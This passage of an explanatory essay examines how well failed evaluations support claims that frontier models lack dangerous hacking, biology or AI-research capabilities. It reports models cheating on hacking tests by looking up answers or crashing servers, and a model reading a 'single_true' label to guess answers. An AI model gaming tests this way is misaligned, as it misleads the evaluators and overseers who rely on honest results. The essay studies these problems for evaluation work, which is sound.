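The researchers proposed that the expert should instead count how many of ten possible actions make progress at each step, then multiply the resulting fractions across the task. This gave an estimate of 98% for the doubling task, but only 24% for the freon calculation, which the agent completed in order 58% of the time. The method assumes that the agent never recovers from an action the expert rejects, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their mistakes. Of these methods, the researchers considered only complete runs reliable enough for critical decisions.

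DeepMind's last fallback can be used even when the model completes no step of the task. A person writes a solution, and the evaluator multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The product can be tiny even for a capable model. For example, if a solution has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a 90% probability, the product is below one in a billion. It is a lower bound on the success rate because it leaves out every other way of solving the task. A low score therefore doesn't support a claim that the model lacks the capability, though a high score could refute one.

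### Forecasting rare successes

Another approach is to measure how close the model comes to success on many tasks and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to requests for dangerous information. For each request in a small set, they calculated the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, even if it never gave that answer in practice. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line showing how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extended the line to much larger numbers of requests.

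When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of the forecasts were too low. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it would be hard to repeat for a hacking task. The model can reach the flag by many sequences of actions, so there is no single answer whose probability the evaluator can calculate. The method also needs hundreds of tasks from the same population. In a set of 30, the ten tasks with the highest probabilities would be a third of the set, which is too large a share to represent an extreme tail.

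Splitting methods estimate a very small probability as a product of larger ones. The program runs many samples, discards those furthest from the rare event, copies and varies the rest, and repeats. If half the samples survive each round, twenty rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. This resembles the milestone method, except that the program sets the levels from a numerical score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used splitting to estimate how often small language models with one to four layers would choose a particular token, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Older methods that search for inputs with the desired effect often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting usually did better than the best older method when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. When underestimates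 were much worse, as they are for a claim of absence, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that works while a response is being written, giving more of the sampling budget to informative partial responses. To use such methods on a cyberattack, an evaluator would need to score how close a half-finished attack is to success. Any score that covers only one route would have the same weakness as milestones.

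Forecasts based on repeated attempts are also hard to check when successes are very rare. Kazdan and colleagues could not test their pass@k forecasts against success rates below one in 10,000, because their data had only 10,000 attempts per problem. Their method also assumes that every task has a success rate above zero. Singh and Singh show how such assumptions affect forecasts for the 140 programming contest problems. Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts at each of 87 problems, which is too few attempts to determine whether its success rate on them is exactly zero or just very low. If it is exactly zero, 71.3% of the 140 problems should remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With a Jeffreys prior for each problem, the figure is 67.8%.

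### When the budget runs out

Some failures happen because the evaluator stops the model too soon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested models on hacking tasks with token limits far higher than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

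The table shows how much the same models' results improved with larger budgets. The time horizons are at 80% reliability and come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The benchmark scores are averages over six models and come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

| Test | Tokens per attempt | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million → 50 million | Time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
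| Hacking tasks, estimate for the leading models | 2.5 million → 50 million | Time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
| FrontierMath (12 hard mathematics problems) | 1 million → 10 million | Score up 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | Score up 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million → 30 million | Score up 0.3 points |
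| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | Score up 0.3 points |

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the study's main set of 71 hacking tasks, so even those scores are lower bounds. But a larger budget does not always help. It brought one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in an international testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, and that higher-spending runs did not necessarily do better on a test of defensive security work.

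The number of answers a model may submit can also limit its score, as the token budget can. On SWE-Bench Pro, letting models submit more than one answer raised the score by 14.4 points, even though nearly doubling the token budget had barely changed it. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they did not. Getting that feedback is more realistic in hacking than in biology.

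Evaluators can often tell in advance that a token budget is too small for a task. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time the task takes a person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 2.5 million tokens could have predicted, without running the test, that no run would succeed.

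After a test, the evaluator can check whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. This requires partial scores, because a model that never completes the task would otherwise score zero at every budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped completing steps well within its budget of 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Three of the other four models were still making progress at the end. If none of these models had finished the attack, that would have been much stronger evidence of inability for Sonnet 4.5 than for those three.

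Larger budgets are affordable for most small evaluations. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 300 attempts would cost roughly $3,000, less than half the cost of a single human baseline for a 160-hour task.

### How lost successes change the bound

Weak tools, refusals and broken tasks have the same effect as a small budget, because they turn some successes into failures. Let s be the share of real successes that the test would record. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is p × s, and the upper bound after n failures is

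p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s, or about 3/(ns)

| Share of successes recorded | Upper bound after 30 failures | Upper bound after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 19% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 48% | 15% |
| 5% | none | 59% |

AISI illustrates the effect of token budgets with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Testing with the smaller budget would record only a sixth of the successes, so 30 failures there would rule out only success rates above 57% at the larger budget.

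The formula assumes that each trial is independent and uses a newly drawn task, and that successes are not all lost together. If a tool is broken in every attempt, s is zero, and more failures add no information about the model. Likewise, if six of 30 tasks are impossible to complete, ten attempts at each of the six add 60 failures but no information about the model.

Evaluators can fix some of these problems instead of estimating s. They can run a human-written solution to each task to check that the scorer accepts it. They can also read the transcripts, which are full records of what the agent did, and exclude attempts that the model refused. If ten of 30 attempts were refusals, the remaining 20 failures give a bound of 13.9%. This bound assumes that the model does not refuse mainly on tasks it could have solved. That assumption is risky for hacking, where the most obviously harmful requests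 may be the simplest.

Weak elicitation is the hardest to quantify. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether better engineering would let the model solve more tasks. A more thorough set-up can show that s was below 1 in the earlier test, but it cannot show that s has now reached 1. An evaluator who is unsure of s can report the bound for several values, so that readers can see how much lost performance would change the decision.

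### Successes obtained by cheating

An evaluation can also record false successes. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. In CAISI's old transcripts, they found models that had looked up answers online and others that had crashed a server when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw. In 2025, successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal set of tasks about known software flaws. The Cybench cases were three solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3.

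These percentages are small, but a single success can decide whether a capability is reported as absent. If a model cheated successfully in 4.8% of attempts, the chance of at least one false success in 30 attempts would be 77%. At 0.3%, the chance would be 9% in 30 attempts and 59% in 300. One false success in 30 attempts raises the upper bound on the success rate from 9.5% to 14.9%.

Newer models also try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so on hacking tasks, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Not all attempts succeed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. CAISI has too many transcripts to review by hand, so it uses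 language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, these models get a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, and a general category for anything else.

When reviewers find a false success, the evaluator should close the loophole and repeat the attempt, or exclude it. Excluding it leaves 29 genuine failures and raises the bound to 9.8%. The evaluator should not count it as a failure, because the agent might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had not been available. Reviewers should also examine failures as carefully as successes. If they read only the successful transcripts, they will remove false successes but miss refusals, broken tools and attempts that ran out of budget, and the corrected results will understate the model's capability.

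## Conclusions that developers and evaluators have published

Most developers release each new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. For each kind of danger, the developer concludes whether the model has reached some level of capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several published claims that a model lacked a dangerous capability were underpowered, and anyone can run a similar check on the system cards of 2026. In several of these cards, the conclusion depends less on counts of successes than on where experts set the threshold or how they judged the model's work.

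### Hacking: below Critical in July, Critical in September

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines two levels of hacking ability. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can, given a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI placed its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High but below Critical in the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on July 9, 2026.

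OpenAI listed only one test for the Critical level, VulnLMP, in which Sol spent days searching for flaws in widely used, well-protected programs. Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but never completed a working exploit. OpenAI treated this as "evidence against classifying it as Critical". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* names two programs, the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and reports that Sol "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit under the conditions tested".

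The bound depends on the total number of programs, which OpenAI did not give. Zero successes on two programs exclude only success rates above 78%, while zero on ten exclude rates above 26%. "Many" is not quantified either. If it means half of all hardened systems, failures on five randomly chosen programs would be enough to rule it out, but if it means one in ten, the evaluator would need 29. The data therefore support the sentence about "the conditions tested", but the failures alone are not enough to support the classification.

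OpenAI also had evidence about why Sol failed, and mainly blamed poor judgment about which flaws deserved more work. This explanation is more informative than a count of failures but not very reassuring, because a model that already has the building blocks may need only slightly better judgment to succeed.

Four weeks later OpenAI was testing its next model, Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. By September 1 it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

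OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that provided much of the evidence. In both, OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no hints. Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the standard protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. In the other test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Two successes on two targets put the lower bound on the success rate at only 22%, so they don't prove that Astra can break into "many" systems. But the main harm of wrongly calling a model Critical is unnecessary safeguards, so it makes sense to require less proof for that conclusion than for the opposite one.

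The same system card includes Irregular's tests on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Seven failures exclude only success rates above 35%. An evaluator who had seen only these results might have reported that Astra could not break into hardened systems, although it had already done so in OpenAI's tests. In those tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's test environment had no public internet access.

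Another of OpenAI's tests, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's own systems. Sol solved one, which gives an upper bound of 20% on its success rate if the challenges are independent draws. That bound may well have been correct for Sol, but it would have been a poor guide to the next model, Astra, which solved ten (45%).

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has said did not involve Astra, is consistent with the July classification, which concerned many hardened systems. But the break-in shows that nobody should have read "below Critical" to mean that OpenAI's models could not attack a real business.

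That September, Anthropic reached a more reassuring conclusion about its own new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic placed it in the lower of the company's two tiers of cyber risk and wrote, "We have yet to see novel offensive capability." The tests support this statement because it covers only what Anthropic has seen. But one of the main tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws and gives the model the patch for each, so even Anthropic's 410 runs could not show whether the model would invent a new kind of attack.

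### A simulated network that stayed unsolved for weeks

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its two simulated networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. It added that the failure on Cooling Tower "does not necessarily show that the model is bad at executing attacks" on industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

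New results confirmed within weeks that this caution was right. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

AISI did not report how many attempts the first version made at Cooling Tower, so it is unclear whether bad luck could explain its failure there. A model with a 30% success rate has a 2.8% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but a 17% chance of failing five in a row. On The Last Ones, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes 18% of the time.

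Either way, Cooling Tower is only one task, so the failure was weak evidence about industrial systems in general. AISI was also careful to keep its positive conclusion within what two tasks can show. It wrote that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

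### Biology: question sets and their human baselines

Question sets give biology evaluations much larger samples. OpenAI uses four of them to judge whether a model reaches its High level for biology, which means the model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat. The table shows Astra's scores. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious upper figure that counts refusals as correct.

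| Question set | Questions | Source of threshold | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

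ProtocolQA is the only set on which Astra stayed below the threshold when judged by the upper confidence bound. Astra scored 45.4%, equivalent to 49 correct answers out of 108, and the exact upper bound is just below the 54% threshold. Even with over a hundred questions, a score almost nine points below the threshold was only just low enough to exclude it.

The threshold is less certain because it is estimated from only 19 people. It is meant to be the score that 80% of experts would fall below, and a 95% interval for the true figure runs from the eighth-best person's score to the best person's. OpenAI would need to test more scientists to narrow that range much, because adding questions would have little effect.

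On the tacit knowledge set, the result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. Counting refusals as failures gives 63%, leaving them out gives 86%, and counting them as successes gives 90%. With a threshold of 80%, only the first method would support a claim that the capability is absent.

OpenAI treated Astra as High because three of the four cautious scores were above their thresholds, but it accepted that later trials in real laboratories might change the conclusion. Results from the four sets also disagree by more than sampling error would explain, although all four are meant to measure laboratory skill. An evaluator who had used only ProtocolQA would have reached the opposite conclusion.

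### Four tests for the highest level of biological risk

OpenAI did claim that its model had not reached the Critical level for biology, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Where OpenAI tested both the released model and a version without safety training, the table shows the better score.

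| What the model predicts | Size of the data | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 1,100 test sequences | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 411 mutations, about half for testing | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well harmless test viruses enter cells | Up to 105 pairings | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve | 30 days of observations | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

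Astra reached none of the thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". The data sets contain hundreds of items, but a model usually applies one method to all the items in a test, so its predictions tend to be good or bad together. The tests therefore count as only four tasks in a sample of biological design problems, and four failures exclude only success rates above 53%.

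The scores are more informative than four results reported only as failures, because three of them are well short of the threshold. Even on the first test, the gap of 0.07 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test used 1,100 sequences. But nobody knows which scores would mean real danger. OpenAI set the three newer thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for each it wrote that choosing a threshold "is difficult".

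Anthropic uses a similar test from the same company, Dyno Therapeutics, with a much lower threshold. It considers a model's ability notable if the model, given no training data, beats a simple use of ESM-2, a program trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 met that threshold. In OpenAI's version, ESM-2 scores 0.288 and the threshold is 0.60, so Astra's 0.528 is far above the kind of threshold Anthropic uses but below OpenAI's. The two versions differ in their data and scoring, but the choice of threshold matters more here than the number of sequences.

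OpenAI also retired a test on which Astra scored 0.0%, both with and without safety training. The threshold was 30%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. In each problem, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. If success meant naming the right protein and no other, picking one protein at random would have scored about 20%. Even with only 43 problems, one for each target protein, someone guessing this way would have had less than a 0.01% chance of scoring zero. Astra's score therefore probably reflects how it answered, for example by naming several proteins or none, and can't show how well it understands protein binding.

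OpenAI gave a different reason for distrusting the test. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label containing "single_true" that there was one right answer.

### When the conclusion rests on a few experts

Anthropic's highest threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold".

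The automated tests do not show this. There were two, each with eight attempts per model in each condition, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's first mark on both. One was the virus-shell test. In the other, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones, and it beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic regards these marks as necessary but not sufficient signs of danger, so passing them doesn't prove that the model has reached CB-2, but it removes one possible reason for saying that it has not. Two tasks also cannot represent the whole of weapons development.

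The conclusion instead rests on people who worked with the model. Specialists rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and none gave it a 4. Two of the three chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With only three chemists, the absence of a 4 is consistent with up to 63% of all such chemists giving one. Their disagreement also suggests that the result depends heavily on which specialists Anthropic asks.

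Anthropic also reported an exercise in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist and an expert in using language models. Two of the five biologists specialized in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

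A clear lead for the specialist teams would be evidence that the model can't replace specialists, but five teams were too few to establish one. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, that would happen by chance one time in ten. If anything, the actual result suggests that the model can replace specialists. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, though the specialists kept a modest edge.

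The weaknesses that reviewers observed are the best support for Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, and presented guesses as firm figures. CB-2 means replacing scarce expertise in the whole process, so a lasting weakness in an essential part counts against the model reaching it, even if the model does most other parts well. Falling short of CB-2 is therefore much easier to show than a complete inability to hack hardened systems, which a single success would refute.

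The released model may not share these weaknesses. The reviewers mostly used an earlier version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were more pronounced. Anthropic acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence, and it placed extra restrictions on the model's use in biology despite concluding that the model was below CB-2.

Anthropic's test for a lower level of biological risk shows that a threshold can also be too hard to reach. Designs for ten pathogens each have to meet five criteria, and the model must succeed on all ten to reach even the level that Anthropic calls "low concern". A model with a 90% chance of success on each would miss that level 65% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one of the ten, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 39%. This result supports Anthropic's statement that its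 models are "not reliably successful at this task". Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in a laboratory.

### AI research: falling short of full replacement

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it can do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's daily use of the model and concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing them.

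Employees' daily use of a model covers far more varied work than any task set. The tasks also come from the right population, since the question is whether the model can do those employees' jobs. But daily use produces no count from which to calculate a bound, and the people judging the model work for the company that wants to release it.

Anthropic also has a test called CoBench. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Anthropic thinks a full replacement for its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. To support the claim that a model isn't a full replacement, the evaluator only has to show that it scores below 85%, which can be true even if it solves many of the tasks.

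A small task set can make it difficult even to show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI tests whether models can find 41 real bugs that took its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, and OpenAI concluded that this was below its threshold for High. The exact 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate is 88%, so the result supports that conclusion with 95% confidence only if the threshold is above 88%. If the threshold were 85%, the figure Anthropic uses, a model exactly at the threshold would score 32 or lower 15% of the time.

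Anthropic looks for faster progress by using an item response model to combine benchmark results into one ability score. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The company's two previous leading models scored 160.7 and 159.5, so the interval is far wider than the differences between the three scores. The interval is probably also too narrow, because Anthropic calculated it by refitting the item response model to random selections of 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, that method gives an interval only about half as wide as it should be. The scores fit Anthropic's conclusion that progress has continued on roughly the same trend, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest acceleration.

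METR tested Mythos 5.1 separately and was more careful in its wording. It ran three evaluations and also studied 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. The model was impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model but below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks. The "likely" is appropriate because the conclusion rests on the two below-expert results and a general view of what research requires.

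### Task sets that models outgrew

Several of these tests are already out of use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose 63 capture-the-flag challenges that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7% on them. By September OpenAI had retired the set, along with CVE-Bench, a collection of real flaws in web applications, because models solved nearly everything in both. It suspects that models can also answer nearly everything in two of its four biology question sets.

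A set chosen this way becomes easier even if models do not improve. Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures were bad luck, so its average on the chosen challenges would probably rise if it tried them again. A score of 96.7% is far too high for this effect to be the main explanation, but it could matter when a developer compares two models whose scores differ by only a few points.

AISI's shorter hacking tasks have a similar problem. Digital Watch describes 95 of them in four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, this would put its success rate at 61% or higher. The result gives no upper limit on the length of task the model can do,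 and AISI acknowledged that the newest models were at the limit of what the set could measure.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that the tasks remain useful for comparing models, and it acknowledges that the results therefore understate what the models can do. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate time horizons.

More tasks of the same difficulty would not help a developer claim that its next model lacks a dangerous capability. That claim requires harder tasks, but developers have often turned to expert judgment instead, as Anthropic did for AI research capabilities.

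### Can an evaluation support a claim of absence at all?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capabilities. They say this is because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out a model's best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

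The original test had recorded only about one in fourteen of those single-attempt successes. With a set-up that weak, 30 failures in a row would not rule out any success rate, even 100%.

In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic. They rate the best inability arguments as strong, meaning that these arguments could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level on their own. This requires a wide margin of safety, which evaluators measure by also testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. If the model fails even those, better tools are unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever tools people add.

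None of the hacking or biology conclusions above had a margin like that. GPT-5.6 Sol already had the building blocks of an exploit. Mythos Preview had completed one simulated network when it failed on the other, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's first mark on both automated tests for CB-2. These were weak inability arguments by the standard of Clymer and colleagues, who rate such arguments as weak for very capable systems. They argue that an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

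A margin can also disappear quickly, as it did on Sandbox Bench. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI lowered its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7 months. At the new rate, a margin of two doublings lasts about nine months instead of 16. The next two leading models performed above the revised trend as well.

Clymer and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want the developer to show that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and to keep watching for better tools. They also suggest that regulators pay outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing against the developer. Irregular, METR and AISI already do some of this work, though they mostly run their own tests on models rather than challenge the developer's reasoning.

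If the tasks are representative, a model's failures can put an upper limit on its success rate with the tools the evaluator used, though Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can limit what a model might do with tools that nobody has built yet. The limit matters if attackers would do no better than the evaluator. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at getting results from the model. Developers have some advantages, such as versions without safety training, large computing budgets and early access. These advantages shrink if someone steals the model or builds better tools after its release. They also offer no reassurance about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no evaluator found.

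The two papers therefore disagree mostly about weak models. Clymer and colleagues' argument is convincing for a small model that fails easy versions of every dangerous task, and those failures are some evidence of the model's limits. For the leading models of 2026, both papers imply that a developer should not rely on failed tests alone.

OpenAI concludes in a system card that Astra is below Critical for biology, but the same card describes the evaluation results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and OpenAI kept the safeguards for the High level in place. When it released Sol, OpenAI gave the uncertainty of its tests as one reason for stronger safeguards and a gradual release. OpenAI therefore used its claims that a model lacks a capability to help decide how strict the safeguards should be. If such a claim were wrong, the safeguards could be too weak, but the model would still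 have some.
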